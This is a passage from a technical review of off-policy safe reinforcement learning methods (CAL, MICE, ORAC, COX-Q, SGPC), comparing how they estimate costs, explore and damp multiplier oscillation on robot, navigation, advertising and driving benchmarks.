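Combining the two repairs should let CAL begin cautiously and become less cautious as it learns, without anyone changing k. If the policy stops oscillating, it collects most of its new data close to one local optimum. The critics then train on many examples of the actions the policy takes, so their estimates converge and the standard deviation shrinks. This shrinks the margin and lets the policy move closer to the true limit.

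Measurements on Hopper and PointButton2 are consistent with this account. The critics' standard deviation fell towards zero, and the bound approached the cost measured in test episodes. The second result is stronger evidence, since the standard deviation could also fall if the critics converged on the same wrong value. CAL with k = 0.5 oscillated less and violated the limit less often during training than a version with a much larger k and no quadratic term.

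### Results against three other off-policy methods

Wu and colleagues compared CAL with SAC-PID, Worst-Case SAC (at a risk level of q = 0.1) and CVPO, using six random seeds. The tasks included Button and Push navigation from Safety Gym and speed-limited runs with robots such as Hopper, Ant, HalfCheetah and Humanoid. In the speed-limited tasks, the cost was the robot's speed, and the limit was half the speed an unconstrained PPO agent reached after a million steps. The cost critics can therefore learn something from every step, which makes these tasks easier for them than the later versions that count only the steps where the speed exceeds a threshold.

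*Constrained Variational Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Cen and colleagues, 2022) introduces CVPO. Each iteration first computes an improved distribution over sampled actions that keeps the estimated cost within the limit and stays close to the current policy, then trains the policy network to imitate that distribution by supervised learning. The first step still uses a multiplier λ, but CVPO solves for it afresh each time as part of a convex problem instead of adjusting it gradually, so a badly tuned learning rate for λ cannot cause oscillation. However, the convex problem uses the cost critic's estimates without correcting them, so an underestimate can still lead to an unsafe policy.

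CAL clearly outperformed the other three on all the tasks tested when data were scarce. Its training cost also became steadier and moved closer to the limit as training went on, at least on the two tasks Wu and colleagues examined in detail.

Part of this advantage could come from additional computation. CAL's update-to-data ratio was 20 on most tasks, 10 on Humanoid and 40 on HalfCheetah, while the other methods mostly kept their lower default ratios. With an ensemble of four to six critics, a ratio of 20 means 80 to 120 cost-critic updates for each step the robot takes. Wu and colleagues ran all the methods with ratios of 1, 10 and 20 on Hopper and PointButton2. More updates raised the rewards of the other methods but did not help them satisfy the constraint, so CAL's better constraint satisfaction on these two tasks does not come from the ratio alone. The test does not show how much of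 CAL's reward advantage on other tasks comes from the ratio.

The ablations, in which the researchers varied one setting at a time, support both repairs:

| Setting | Effect |
|---|---|
| k = 0 | Significantly more violations. On PointButton2 and CarButton1, the final policy still exceeded the limit. |
| Large k | Lower training and test costs, but less reward if k is too large. |
| κ = 0 | Severe oscillation, which reduced reward and constraint satisfaction. |
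| Large κ | Less oscillation, but slower growth in reward. |
| More critics | Generally lower cost, mainly on the difficult CarButton2 task. |

The k = 0 version failed even though it still averages several critics. Averaging reduces random error, but on these tasks it was not enough without a margin.

Wu and colleagues present CAL's small number of settings as an advantage. The margin k carries over well between tasks, and they used 0.5 on all of them except PointPush1, where they used 0.8. The quadratic coefficient κ does not carry over well, and they set it to 10 on most tasks, 100 on Ant and 1,000 on HalfCheetah and Humanoid. Since κ converts a squared cost into units of reward, its best value depends on the scale of both, so a new task requires a search over a wide range. On a physical robot, that search would itself cause constraint violations.

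### A trial on an advertising platform

Wu and colleagues, several of whom worked at the Chinese online services company Meituan, also tested CAL in a real advertising market. They used a large platform where an automated policy bids for slots on behalf of advertisers. Each advertiser sets a maximum daily payment and a target return on investment, the revenue earned per unit of payment. The policy should maximise total payments while meeting each advertiser's target.

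A formula computes an initial bid by multiplying the predicted probabilities of a click and a purchase by the predicted sales value, then dividing by the target return. The policy scales this bid by a factor between 0.5 and 1.5. The reward is the payment for a successful bid, and the cost is minus the revenue it produces. An advertiser starts the day with the constraint violated, because there is no revenue yet, and can satisfy it only as sales accumulate, which is the reverse of the usual situation in robotics.

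The trial covered 47,244 advertisers and 204.8 million bidding records over four weeks. Each policy stayed fixed for a week and could learn from stored data only once before the next week. This schedule makes replay essential, and it makes caution valuable because a policy that violates its constraint keeps doing so for a week. Each advertiser switched among the different algorithms' policies so that differences between advertisers would not distort the comparison.

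The table shows the last two weeks. CUP is an on-policy method that first improves the reward and then moves the policy back towards the constraint.

| Algorithm | Week 3: payments; violations | Week 4: payments; violations |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-Case SAC | 0; 22.6% | 25.6; 22.7% |
| SAC-PID | 29.7; 23.1% | 58.2; 23.1% |
| CVPO | 25.2; 21.4% | 51.1; 20.5% |
| CUP | 59.5; 20.9% | 95.8; 19.5% |
| CAL | 208.7; 18.2% | 226.4; 17.3% |

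CAL had the highest payments and the lowest violation rate in both weeks, but its lead in payments is hard to interpret because the company normalised the figures to keep its data confidential. The value of 0 for Worst-Case SAC suggests that the company subtracted a baseline, since a policy that bought nothing would be unlikely to have a violation rate of 22.6 per cent. If so, CAL did not necessarily generate more than twice the payments of CUP, even though their normalised figures were 226.4 and 95.8.

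The violation rates are easier to compare, and they differ much less. In week 4, CAL's rate was 2.2 percentage points below CUP's, but CAL still missed the target in about one case in six. The trial therefore supports CAL as the best of the five methods under infrequent updates, but does not show that it reliably satisfies the constraint there. Four weeks also allow very few policy updates, and the trial was run only once, so its results give no estimate of chance variation.

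### Rare costs and frequent updates

The safety margin is least effective when costs are rare. The upper bound is meant to overestimate the cost, but early in training on PointButton2 it did not. Wu and colleagues attribute this to the sparse cost signal. If only one stored transition in 200 has a nonzero cost, a batch of 256 contains about one such transition. All the critics then learn mostly from zeros and produce similarly low estimates, so the margin is small when the estimates are least accurate.

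*Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration* later found similar evidence on five navigation tasks by comparing the critics' estimates with recorded test episodes. The critics underestimated costs early in training, and during that phase the policies violated the limit in both training and testing. The paper concludes that this bias, not the way the robot explores, is the main obstacle when costs are sparse. It proposes replaying informative transitions more often.

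Tetteh and Fleming do something similar in their controller OQ-SAC. They draw a quarter of each critic batch from the 10 per cent of stored transitions with the highest immediate cost. If 2.5 per cent of all stored transitions have a cost and the rest of the batch is sampled uniformly, transitions with a cost make up about 8 per cent of the batch, more than three times their share of the stored data.

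This sampling also introduces a bias if the same action sometimes has a cost and sometimes does not. In this example, the critic would estimate a 10 per cent chance of a cost as about 28 per cent, unless the training loss corrects for the sampling. Overestimating the cost is at least the safer error. The bias does not arise if the state and action fully determine the cost.

A high update-to-data ratio can cause the opposite problem. The 2026 navigation study reran CAL with the ratio reduced from 20 to 1, on the grounds that the higher setting was too conservative for tasks with sparse costs. Wu and colleagues had used 20 successfully on PointButton2, also a sparse-cost task, so the right ratio probably depends on the implementation and the cost limit. Lowering the ratio loses some of the sample efficiency that CAL was designed to provide.

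### A memory of unsafe states

MICE (Memory-driven Intrinsic Cost Estimation), the method that Gao and colleagues published in 2025, addresses the same bias without relying on disagreement. As described earlier, it stores states in which the agent incurred a cost and adds an artificial "intrinsic" cost to new states that resemble them. The cost critic's target becomes

y = c + βc_I + γQ_c(s′, a′),

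where c_I is the intrinsic cost and β its weight. In contrast to CAL's margin, the correction enters the target, so it also raises the estimates for states that lead up to a dangerous one.

To compute c_I, MICE compresses each state with a fixed random projection and finds the ten most similar states in memory. Each of these states contributes 0.001/(l² + 0.001), where l is its distance from the new state, and c_I is the square root of the sum. This gives 3.16 if all ten neighbours are identical to the new state, 0.95 if they are all at a distance of 0.1, and 0.10 if they are all at a distance of 1. MICE then normalises c_I to keep training stable.

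MICE adjusts the weight β to the critic's measured error and also multiplies it by γⁿ at the nth update, so the intrinsic cost fades. With γ = 0.99, this factor is 0.37 after 100 updates and 0.007 after 500. The convergence proof depends on this fading and covers only estimates stored in a table. It therefore shows that the correction eventually stops distorting the estimate, but not that a neural network's estimate will be unbiased by then.

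The theoretical bound on violations is also weak in practice. For the trust region size used in the experiments, the next policy's discounted cost is at most the cost limit d, minus the expected discounted intrinsic cost, plus about 1,400 times its largest average cost advantage in any state. With a discounted limit of 2.5, the last term usually makes the bound too loose to be useful.

The experimental evidence is stronger. Gao and colleagues trained versions of MICE based on CPO and on the PID multiplier for ten million steps with six seeds. MICE's estimation error approached zero, while the other methods' critics still underestimated the cost. On the speed-limited tasks, the MICE policies stayed within the limit throughout training.

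In a comparison directly relevant to CAL, Gao and colleagues gave the PID method two cost critics on the Goal task with the Point and Car robots and used the larger estimate, which is the same as an upper confidence bound with two critics and k = 1. This reduced the underestimation but did not eliminate it, and MICE came closer to the true cost and satisfied the constraint better. They attribute the remaining bias to correlation between the two critics, which matches the weakness of ensembles shown in the table above. However, the test did not include CAL's larger ensemble or its quadratic term.

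Another test replaced the intrinsic cost with a constant of 3, 5 or 15 in every state. All three constants reduced performance, and 5 led to more violations than 3. A uniform increase does not help the actor identify which actions to avoid, so the correction has to be larger in dangerous states than in safe ones.

MICE can correct a cost estimate only near states where the agent has already incurred a cost, so its memory does not help with hazards the agent has never encountered. The critics in an ensemble may disagree about such hazards and so keep the agent away from them. Near familiar hazards, however, the critics may share an error that MICE's memory would correct.

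Gao and colleagues tested MICE only with on-policy algorithms. The 2026 navigation study suggests that the idea could also work off-policy, but the replay buffer removes two conditions that MICE relies on. MICE's memory holds unsafe states from the previous policy, and a trust region keeps the next policy close enough for those states to remain relevant. Transitions in a replay buffer come from many older policies, and SAC has no trust region. MICE also needs fresh trajectories to measure the true cost when it adjusts β, so an off-policy version would have to run its current policy regularly or accept an outdated correction. Finally, MICE compares every training sample with the whole memory, which would take a lot of computation at CAL's 20 updates per step.

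## ORAC and COX-Q: the cost of exploring

Correcting the cost critic can bring the learned policy within its limit, but a different policy may be gathering the data. Off-policy critics can learn from any action, so a designer can have the robot explore in ways the learned policy would not. Suppose the learned policy has a cost of 20 per episode against a limit of 25, and the exploring policy has a cost of 60. A multiplier updated from the critic reflects only the learned policy's cost, so the penalty stays low. The robot then exceeds its limit by 35 in every training episode, which adds up to 35,000 over the 1,000 episodes of a million-step run.

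A multiplier updated from training episodes, as in OmniSafe, responds to the 60 instead, so the learned policy gives up reward even though exploration caused the excess. On-policy methods avoid both problems because they act with the same policy they are training.

### A separate policy for gathering data

SAC explores by sampling actions around the policy's mean, with no preference for one side over the other. *Better Exploration with Optimistic Actor-Critic* (2019) replaced this with a second policy that leans towards actions whose reward might be high. It takes an upper bound on the reward, the critics' mean plus a multiple of their disagreement, and moves the mean action in the direction in which this bound rises:

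μ_E = μ_T + √(2δ) Σg/√(gᵀΣg).

Here μ_T is the learned policy's mean action, μ_E is the exploring policy's mean action, g is the slope of the bound at μ_T, and Σ is the learned policy's covariance matrix, which describes its spread. δ limits the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two policies, a measure of how much they differ. With one action dimension, the formula shifts the mean by √(2δ) standard deviations, or one standard deviation when δ = 0.5. The exploring policy chooses actions only during training, and the user deploys the learned policy.

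The further the exploring policy moves from the learned policy, the less the replay buffer resembles what the learned policy would experience. *Off-policy Reinforcement Learning with Optimistic Exploration and Distribution Correction* (2021) removes the limit on divergence between the two policies and instead corrects the policy's gradient for this mismatch. The two constrained methods below keep the limit and don't correct the gradient for the mismatch.

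### How ORAC weighs reward against cost

McCarthy, Marinescu and colleagues (2025), in *Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, added optimistic exploration to Worst-Case SAC. Their method, ORAC (Optimistic Risk-averse Actor Critic), explores in the direction that raises

Q_r^UB − λ̄Q_c^LB,

where Q_r^UB is the upper bound on reward and Q_c^LB is a lower bound on the CVaR of the cost. To compute the lower bound, ORAC subtracts a multiple of the cost critics' disagreement from each predicted quantile, then averages the quantiles in the expensive tail.

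The lower bound reverses CAL's treatment of uncertainty. In the earlier example, four critics predicted costs with a mean of 2.5 and a standard deviation of 0.46. CAL's usual margin raises the estimate to 2.73, so its actor tends to avoid the action. ORAC's exploring policy lowers the estimate to 2.04 and tends to try the action, because its true cost might be low.

The weight on cost is λ̄ = max(0, λ − (d − Q_c^LB)), which has the same form as CAL's effective multiplier with κ = 1. With λ = 0.8 and a discounted limit of 2.5, a lower bound of 3.5 raises the weight to 1.8, while a bound of 2.0 reduces it to 0.3. The weight is zero when the bound is 1.7 or lower, and the robot then explores for reward alone.

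In the formula as printed, the setting of 4 shifts the mean action by four standard deviations at the start of training, and the shift falls linearly to zero by the end. In one dimension, the learned policy would choose an action at least four standard deviations out in that direction only about once in 30,000 samples.

### ORAC's results

A small maze shows why a cautious agent might need optimism. A short path to the goal passes a block where a guard appears with a probability of 15 or 10 per cent. Crossing the block costs 20 if the guard is there and 2 otherwise, so the average cost is 4.7 or 3.8, below the limit of 5. But at a risk level of q = 0.05, which averages over the worst 5 per cent of episodes, the cost is 20. A longer path always costs 4, so it is the best choice at that risk level.

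SAC-Lag, which constrains only the mean cost, took the short path in every run. Worst-Case SAC found the long path in six of ten runs with the more frequent guard and three of ten with the rarer one, and otherwise often reached neither path. ORAC found the long path in all ten runs with the more frequent guard and eight of ten with the rarer one. Over both settings, ORAC succeeded in 18 of 20 runs and Worst-Case SAC in nine of 20, a difference that would rarely arise by chance. McCarthy and colleagues think Worst-Case SAC overestimates the cost of the long path and so never explores it enough to correct the error. They had also placed a small bonus in one corner of the maze to encourage exploration of that path.

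The gains on Safety-Gymnasium are less clear. Each cell in the table gives the reward, the mean cost and the average cost of the worst half, for episodes of 400 steps with a limit of 10 on the last figure.

| Method | PointGoal1 | PointButton1 |
|---|---|---|
| SAC-Lag | 35.1; 15.5; 25.4 | 14.6; 19.7; 29.4 |
| Worst-Case SAC, original quantile critic | 34.9; 8.0; 14.3 | 16.2; 14.8; 25.8 |
| Worst-Case SAC, revised CVaR estimate | 33.8; 5.0; 8.7 | 14.2; 6.7; 11.9 |
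| ORAC, revised CVaR estimate | 34.2; 4.9; 8.9 | 13.9; 5.4; 9.6 |

The second row comes from five training runs per task and the others from ten. Most of the improvement in safety comes from the revised estimate, which McCarthy and colleagues adopted from earlier work because the original quantile critic failed to meet the tail limit. It uses the identity

CVaR_q(X) = min over b of { b + E[max(0, X − b)]/q }.

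For a fixed threshold b, the right-hand side is an ordinary average, which they expect to be easier to optimise. Adding optimistic exploration then lowers the worst-half cost on PointButton1 from 11.9 to 9.6, but this drop is smaller than either standard deviation between runs (2.8 and 3.5). The differences in reward are also within one standard deviation.

ORAC's compliance on PointButton1 also depends on its settings. McCarthy and colleagues tried two other values for optimism about cost and two for optimism about reward, with four runs each. All four alternatives exceeded the limit, with worst-half costs between 10.3 and 14.3. With two, three, five and eight cost critics, the worst-half costs were 9.9, 14.6, 9.6 and 14.1, respectively. This irregular pattern suggests that chance differences between runs are about as large as the effect of exploration.

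ORAC did better on CityLearn, a simulator in which the agent controls a building's temperature and electricity use, and power cuts occur regardless of its actions. ORAC's reward was −1,299, compared with −1,418 for Worst-Case SAC, and the two had nearly the same cost in the worst 5 per cent of episodes (703 and 700, against a limit of 720). SAC-Lag had a higher reward, −606, but even its mean cost, 773, was over the limit.

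All these costs come from test episodes. McCarthy and colleagues report no training costs. They state that ORAC "does not guarantee safe exploration" and aims only for a safe policy at deployment. They suggest switching between optimism and caution depending on whether the agent is meeting its constraint.

### COX-Q: choosing a direction

COX-Q (Constrained Optimistic eXploration Q-learning), published in March 2026, tries to hold the cost incurred during training to the limit as well. Li, Kooij and Spaan describe it in *Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration*, which ICLR lists as *Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Cost-Constrained Optimistic Exploration*. COX-Q first chooses which direction to shift the mean action, then how far to shift it.

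If the predicted mean cost is within the limit, COX-Q follows g_r, the slope of the reward bound. The paper's pseudo-code instead uses the more cautious g_r − λg_c in this case, where g_c is the slope of the lower bound on cost. If the predicted cost exceeds the limit, COX-Q starts from g_r − λg_c and checks whether a small step in that direction would lower the reward or raise the cost. If so, it uses the closest direction that does neither.

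For example, suppose a robot's action consists of throttle and left turn, with a hazard ahead on the left. More throttle raises the reward, so g_r = (4, 0). Both throttle and turning left raise the cost, so g_c = (2, 2). The policy's spread is the same in both dimensions, so Σ can be left out. With λ = 0.5, the starting direction is

(4, 0) − 0.5 × (2, 2) = (3, −1).

Per unit of step, the reward changes by 4 × 3 = 12, and the cost changes by 2 × 3 − 2 × 1 = 4. The robot is already over its limit, and this step would take it further over. COX-Q therefore removes the part of the direction that points along g_c. The squared length of g_c is 8, so it subtracts 4/8 of g_c and gets

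(3, −1) − 0.5 × (2, 2) = (2, −2).

The cost now stays the same and the reward still rises by 8. The robot speeds up less and steers further away from the hazard. A larger λ can cause the opposite conflict, as the table shows.

| λ | Starting direction | Change in reward; cost | Final direction | Change in reward; cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | (3, −1) | +12; +4 | (2, −2) | +8; 0 |
| 1.5 | (1, −3) | +4; −4 | (1, −3) | +4; −4 |
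| 3 | (−2, −6) | −8; −16 | (0, −6) | 0; −12 |

With λ = 3, the starting direction would also make the robot slow down. The projection removes that part and leaves only the turn away from the hazard. In this example, λ affects the final direction only between 1 and 2. Below 1 the result is always (2, −2), and above 2 it points along (0, −1).

If throttle were the only action, reward and cost would rise together and no direction could satisfy both conditions. The projection would then be zero, and the robot would explore with only the learned policy's ordinary randomness. A speed limit sets reward directly against cost, but a legged robot has many joints, so it can still look for movements that improve its reward without making it faster.

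### COX-Q: limiting the step

The projection sets only the direction of the step. The divergence limit δ sets its maximum size, and COX-Q shortens the step if the predicted mean cost would otherwise exceed the cost limit. Suppose the discounted cost limit is 2.5, the predicted cost is 2.3, and a full step would add 0.5. Only 0.2 can be added, so the exploring policy takes 40 per cent of the step. If the predicted cost is already 2.6 and the step would raise it further, the step is zero. If the step would lower the cost, the exploring policy takes the full step.

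The shortening rule can switch abruptly between a full step and no step, because it uses the slope of the critics' mean cost, whereas the projection uses the slope of the lower bound on cost. In the first row of the table, the lower bound does not change along (2, −2). COX-Q takes the full step if the mean's slope is (2, 2.2), because the mean cost then falls slightly, but takes no step if the slope is (2, 1.8), because the mean cost then rises slightly. Li, Kooij and Spaan describe similar jumps near the optimum, where they act like additional noise on the action.

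They therefore also adjust δ to measured costs. COX-Q averages the costs of recent transitions in the replay buffer and reduces δ when the average is above the limit. The average is per step, so the limit must also be per step. An implementation also has to correct the sign in the printed rule, which minimises δ × (d − recent cost) and would lengthen the exploratory step whenever the robot exceeded its limit. The paper's explanation and driving experiments show that the researchers intended the reverse.

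### Dropping the lowest cost estimates

The shortened step relies on the cost critics, so COX-Q also changes how they learn. It adapts truncated quantile critics, which *Controlling Overestimation Bias with Truncated Mixture of Continuous Distributional Quantile Critics* (2020) introduced for rewards. Several critics each predict quantiles of the future return. To counter overestimation, the algorithm pools these quantiles, drops the highest few and trains every critic towards the rest. For costs, COX-Q drops the lowest few instead.

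Suppose one cost critic predicts quantiles of 0, 1 and 5, and another predicts 0, 2 and 4. The pooled values are 0, 0, 1, 2, 4 and 5, with a mean of 2. Dropping the lowest value raises the mean to 2.4, and dropping the lowest two raises it to 3. Like CAL's margin, this correction is zero when all the predictions are the same, even if they are wrong.

Unlike CAL's margin, truncation changes the critics' targets, so its effect accumulates over time. *Automating Control of Overestimation Bias for Reinforcement Learning* (2021) notes that the reward version is sensitive to how many values it drops and that the best number differs between environments. In the COX-Q experiments, Li, Kooij and Spaan dropped five cost values on the locomotion tasks and none on navigation or driving, so only the locomotion results test truncation for costs.

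### Results on locomotion and navigation

Li, Kooij and Spaan compared COX-Q with their own reruns of earlier methods, using ten seeds per method. Their version of CAL made fewer updates per step than the original and lacked the random selection of critics that Wu and colleagues had used. The code for ORAC was not available, so they reimplemented the method. They found their version unstable on the locomotion tasks and gave it COX-Q's critics there. They also ran the quantile version of Worst-Case SAC.

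On the speed-limited tasks with Hopper, Walker2d, Ant and Humanoid, COX-Q learned quickly and soon had almost no test cost. Its training cost settled near the limit, while each of the other off-policy methods had a higher training cost on at least one task. Methods that predicted only a mean cost, including CAL, learned more slowly than those that predicted a distribution. On Humanoid, none of the other methods made the robot walk fast enough to reach the speed limit. The main text gives the cost limit as 5 per episode, but the appendix gives it as 25, so the training costs are hard to compare with those in other studies.

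When test cost is near zero but training cost is near the limit, exploration accounts for nearly all of the allowed cost, and the deployed policy is more cautious than the limit requires. Li, Kooij and Spaan attribute the low test cost to truncation and off-policy learning. Replay could also contribute, because the exploring policy fills the buffer with risky states, which can push λ higher than necessary for the learned policy.

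To separate the effects of COX-Q's parts, the researchers also trained one version without optimistic exploration and another that explored like ORAC. All three versions achieved higher reward than the other methods, so the critics account for most of the gain. On locomotion tasks, both kinds of optimistic exploration raised the training cost, but COX-Q's kept it within the limit and ORAC's did not. Someone who mainly wants to avoid violations during training might therefore keep the critics and leave out optimistic exploration.

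The five navigation tasks had a cost limit of 10 per 400-step episode. COX-Q's reward matched or exceeded that of the other methods, most clearly on CarButton1, CarButton2 and PointPush1, and its training and test costs both ended below the limit. The errors in its cost estimates approached zero, while the estimates of every other method, including the reruns of CAL and Worst-Case SAC, were too high or unstable.

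However, how the robot explored made little difference in the navigation tasks. Reward and cost gradients conflicted in fewer than 10 per cent of the first 200,000 steps, and in fewer than 2 per cent on PointPush1. Obstacles are sparse, so both gradients are close to zero most of the time. The researchers consider underestimated cost the main bottleneck in these tasks.

*COP-Q*, a follow-up from the same group, focuses on estimating reward and cost rather than on exploration. Li, Zanger and colleagues (2026) point out that ORAC, CAL and similar methods assess the uncertainty of reward and cost separately, although the two are often correlated. COP-Q's critics predict both reward and cost, and the method uses the correlation to avoid lowering the reward estimate more than necessary while keeping the cost estimate cautious. They report competitive or better sample efficiency than representative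 earlier methods on locomotion and navigation.

### Driving in traffic

Li, Kooij and Spaan also trained cars in SMARTS, a traffic simulator in which the surrounding vehicles react to the car being trained. The car has to overtake a slow vehicle on a two-lane road, or turn left and change lanes at an intersection or T-junction without traffic lights. It earns reward for distance and for reaching its goal. Colliding, leaving the road or driving on the wrong side has a cost of 10 and ends the episode. The cost limit was 0.01 per episode, which allows one such event in 1,000 episodes.

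The researchers set the limit this low so that the car would exceed it throughout training, which is when COX-Q has to resolve conflicts. They did not adjust δ, because doing so would have reduced exploration to zero. Since they also dropped no cost quantiles, the driving results test only the projection and the shortened step. ORAC used the same truncated critics as COX-Q. The table shows counts from 2,000 test episodes and, in the last row for each scenario, the number of collisions and road departures over 512,000 training steps.

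| Scenario | Count | SAC-Lag | CAL | ORAC | COX-Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overtaking | Test collisions | 194 | 186 | 97 | 99 |
| | Off-road or wrong side | 2 | 7 | 3 | 4 |
| | Ran out of time | 2 | 1 | 887 | 0 |
| | Unsafe training events | 1,570 | 1,544 | 3,215 | 1,665 |
| Intersection | Test collisions | 33 | 23 | 18 | 12 |
| | Off-road or wrong side | 20 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| | Ran out of time | 0 | 1 | 12 | 0 |
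| | Unsafe training events | 1,755 | 739 | 3,589 | 1,123 |
| T-junction | Test collisions | 55 | 36 | 28 | 21 |
| | Off-road or wrong side | 26 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| | Ran out of time | 0 | 17 | 86 | 5 |
| | Unsafe training events | 1,965 | 1,675 | 3,837 | 1,794 |

COX-Q's advantage over ORAC is clearest in training, where COX-Q had between a third and a half as many unsafe events. In the overtaking tests, the two had about the same number of collisions, but ORAC's car ran out of time in 44 per cent of episodes. At the intersection, the difference between 18 and 12 collisions could easily be chance, even if we compare only these two trained policies. Each method was trained only once, so the table cannot show how much a second run would differ.

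CAL gathered its data more safely than COX-Q in all three scenarios, and SAC-Lag did so in overtaking. At the intersection, COX-Q had 384 more unsafe events in training than CAL, but its trained policy had only 14 collisions and road departures in 2,000 test episodes, compared with 24 for CAL. The car would have to drive about 77,000 episodes before COX-Q's lower accident rate made up for the additional unsafe events in training. The same calculation gives about 16,000 episodes at the T-junction and 2,700 for overtaking. Training accidents in a simulator do no harm, so COX-Q's policy is the better choice there. For training on a real road, these figures would favour CAL at the intersection unless the car stayed in use for a long time.

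None of the methods came close to meeting the limit. COX-Q's best result, 14 events in 2,000 episodes, is seven times the permitted rate. Some of the overtaking collisions may have been unavoidable, because other vehicles in the simulator change lanes instantly and without signalling.

Rare costs are hard to learn from, so the researchers tried giving the car a cost for dangerous situations as well as for accidents, based on the time left before a potential collision. This sped up early learning, but the final policy was worse. When they gave collisions a higher cost than leaving the road, the car learned to drive off the road to avoid them.

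### Why the exploration limit can fail

COX-Q's step rule compares the cost limit with the cost predicted by the critics. On the navigation tasks, with γ = 0.975, the limit of 10 per episode is a discounted limit of 1.0. Suppose the true discounted cost of the learned policy's action is 1.5, but the critics predict 0.6. Because the prediction is below the limit, COX-Q follows the slope of the reward alone and allows a step that adds up to 0.4 to the predicted cost. The true cost is above the limit, so the step should have reduced the cost instead. Liu and colleagues note that an error in their own method's cost critic likewise shifts the threshold that separates safe from unsafe actions.

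Such errors are most likely for the actions the exploring policy chooses. This policy favours actions on which the critics disagree, usually because the buffer contains few examples of them, and the step rule extrapolates the critics' slope to an action that may be several standard deviations away. Li, Kooij and Spaan acknowledge that COX-Q does not effectively control the training cost while the critics are unreliable, especially early in training.

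Even with a perfect critic, the step rule would not limit the total cost of exploring. Q_c(s, a) is the cost of taking action a once and following the learned policy afterwards, but the exploring policy departs from the learned one at every step. Suppose the learned policy has a discounted cost of 2.0 from every state and the limit is 2.5. An action that adds an immediate cost of 0.5 on average just passes the check. The next state again has a predicted cost of 2.0, so a similar action passes again. Over 1,000 steps, exploration would add 500 to the episode's cost without ever breaking the rule.

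Only the adjustment of δ responds to this accumulation, because it uses the costs the exploring robot incurred. It acts after the violations have happened, and it can at most shrink the exploratory step to zero. If the learned policy itself exceeds the limit, as it did early in the navigation runs, the training cost stays too high until the critics and the multiplier correct the policy.

*Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (2026) avoids the accumulation by keeping a running total of the discounted cost in each episode. The robot switches to a policy already known to be safe when further exploration could break the limit, which the method judges using a cautious estimate of that policy's future cost. Riskier exploration happens in a learned model of the environment. The method guarantees safety while the robot gathers data, but it needs a safe policy from the start. McCarthy and colleagues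 object to such requirements in earlier safe exploration methods, which they say can also explore too cautiously in complex environments.

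## SGPC: damping oscillation at the cost limit

Even a policy that never explores optimistically tends to cross its cost limit repeatedly, because the multiplier λ lags behind changes in cost. Liu and colleagues designed the Safety-Guiding Policy Constraint (SGPC) to stop this oscillation. It adds a second penalty to the actor's loss in SAC-Lag or TD3-Lag that keeps its weight while the policy is within the limit.

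### One cycle of oscillation

In OmniSafe's results for Ant, slowing down pays off once λ exceeds about 3.8. With a limit of 25, a cycle runs as follows.

1. λ is 2 and the robot speeds in 100 steps per episode. λ rises, but speeding still pays, so the cost rises too.
2. λ passes 3.8 and the robot slows down. Its cost is still above 25, so λ keeps rising until the cost reaches the limit.
3. The robot now complies and λ falls. But λ is still above 3.8, so the robot goes on slowing down and gives up reward it could have kept.
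4. λ drops below 3.8 and the reward pulls the robot back towards speeding. λ is at its lowest just as the cost crosses 25 again.

The multiplier therefore peaks a quarter of a cycle after the cost. Stooke and colleagues observed this lag when they trained the four-legged Doggo robot to press buttons.

In the one-parameter example from the discussion of CAL, reward and cost both equal x. If λ changes at the rate η(x − d), a cycle lasts 2π/√η. If the cost starts at the limit with λ = 0, it swings by 1/√η to either side. A multiplier that learns at a quarter of the speed therefore doubles both the length of the cycle and the size of the violations. Stooke and colleagues found the same tendency in their experiments. They also point out that convergence proofs have relied on λ changing more slowly than the policy, and that a slow multiplier allows many violations before the penalty takes full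 effect.

A cost critic that lags behind the policy makes λ overshoot further, much as old replayed states do, because it still predicts the earlier cost after the robot has changed speed. To gauge the effect, suppose the reward levels off as x grows, so that ẋ = 1 − λ − 0.5(x − d). Suppose also that λ responds to a cost estimate that approaches the true cost at a rate equal to their difference divided by T.

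| Critic's lag T | Length of a cycle | Size of each swing relative to the last |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.5 | 0.2 |
| 0.67 | 7.3 | 1.0 |
| 1 | 7.9 | 1.4 |

Without a lag, the oscillation soon dies out. A lag of 0.67, about a tenth of a cycle, sustains it indefinitely, and a longer lag makes it grow. Real critics may need thousands of updates to correct an error shared by all states. OmniSafe avoids this lag by using measured episode costs, but averaging them introduces a different one.

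Other recent papers explain the oscillation similarly. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods*, attribute it to λ lagging behind the changing policy. They lower the limit gradually from the agent's initial cost to d, so that λ doesn't have to respond to a large violation all at once. *How Does the Lagrangian Guide Safe Reinforcement Learning through Diffusion Models?* (2026) adds that old replay data increase the bias and variance of cost estimates, which makes λ oscillate more.

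Liu and colleagues also suspect that a policy that keeps leaving the safe region gathers little data inside it, so its reward critics may be unreliable where the policy should be improving. Keeping the policy within the cost limit might therefore also help it learn to earn more reward.

### Searching for a safer action nearby

During each actor update, SGPC takes a replayed state s and the action a that the current actor proposes there. It draws 15 small random changes to the action on velocity tasks, or 63 on navigation tasks, from a Gaussian with a standard deviation of 0.1. It clips the results to the permitted range and adds "no change" as another candidate. Leaving aside a correction explained below, it then picks the change Δa that minimises

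0.1‖Δa‖₁ + max(0, Q_c(s, a + Δa) − d),

where ‖Δa‖₁ is the sum of the absolute changes in all action dimensions.

Suppose the discounted limit is 2.5 and the critic predicts a cost of 3.0 for the actor's action, so "no change" scores 0.5. Reducing the throttle by 0.1 lowers the predicted cost to 2.7 and scores 0.01 + 0.2 = 0.21. Reducing it by 0.2 and steering 0.1 to the right lowers the predicted cost to 2.4 and scores 0.03, so SGPC chooses this change. If the critic had predicted 2.5 or less for the original action, SGPC would have left it unchanged.

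The chosen action does not have to satisfy the cost limit, because a nearby improvement is enough to give the direction for the actor's update. Liu and colleagues considered computing the nearest action that satisfies the limit, but such an action may not exist, and finding it would take too much computation.

The robot acts with the unmodified actor in training and deployment and never executes the modified action, so SGPC needs no safety filter at run time. For the same reason, SGPC can't stop a dangerous action during training and reduces violations only as the actor learns.

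### The losses and the second multiplier

SAC-SGPC keeps SAC-Lag's actor loss before the division by 1 + λ, written J_orig here, and adds a guided loss that evaluates the critics at the modified action:

J_guide = E[α log π(a|s) − min(Q_r1, Q_r2)(s, a + Δa) + λQ_c(s, a + Δa) + μ‖sg(a + Δa) − a‖₁].

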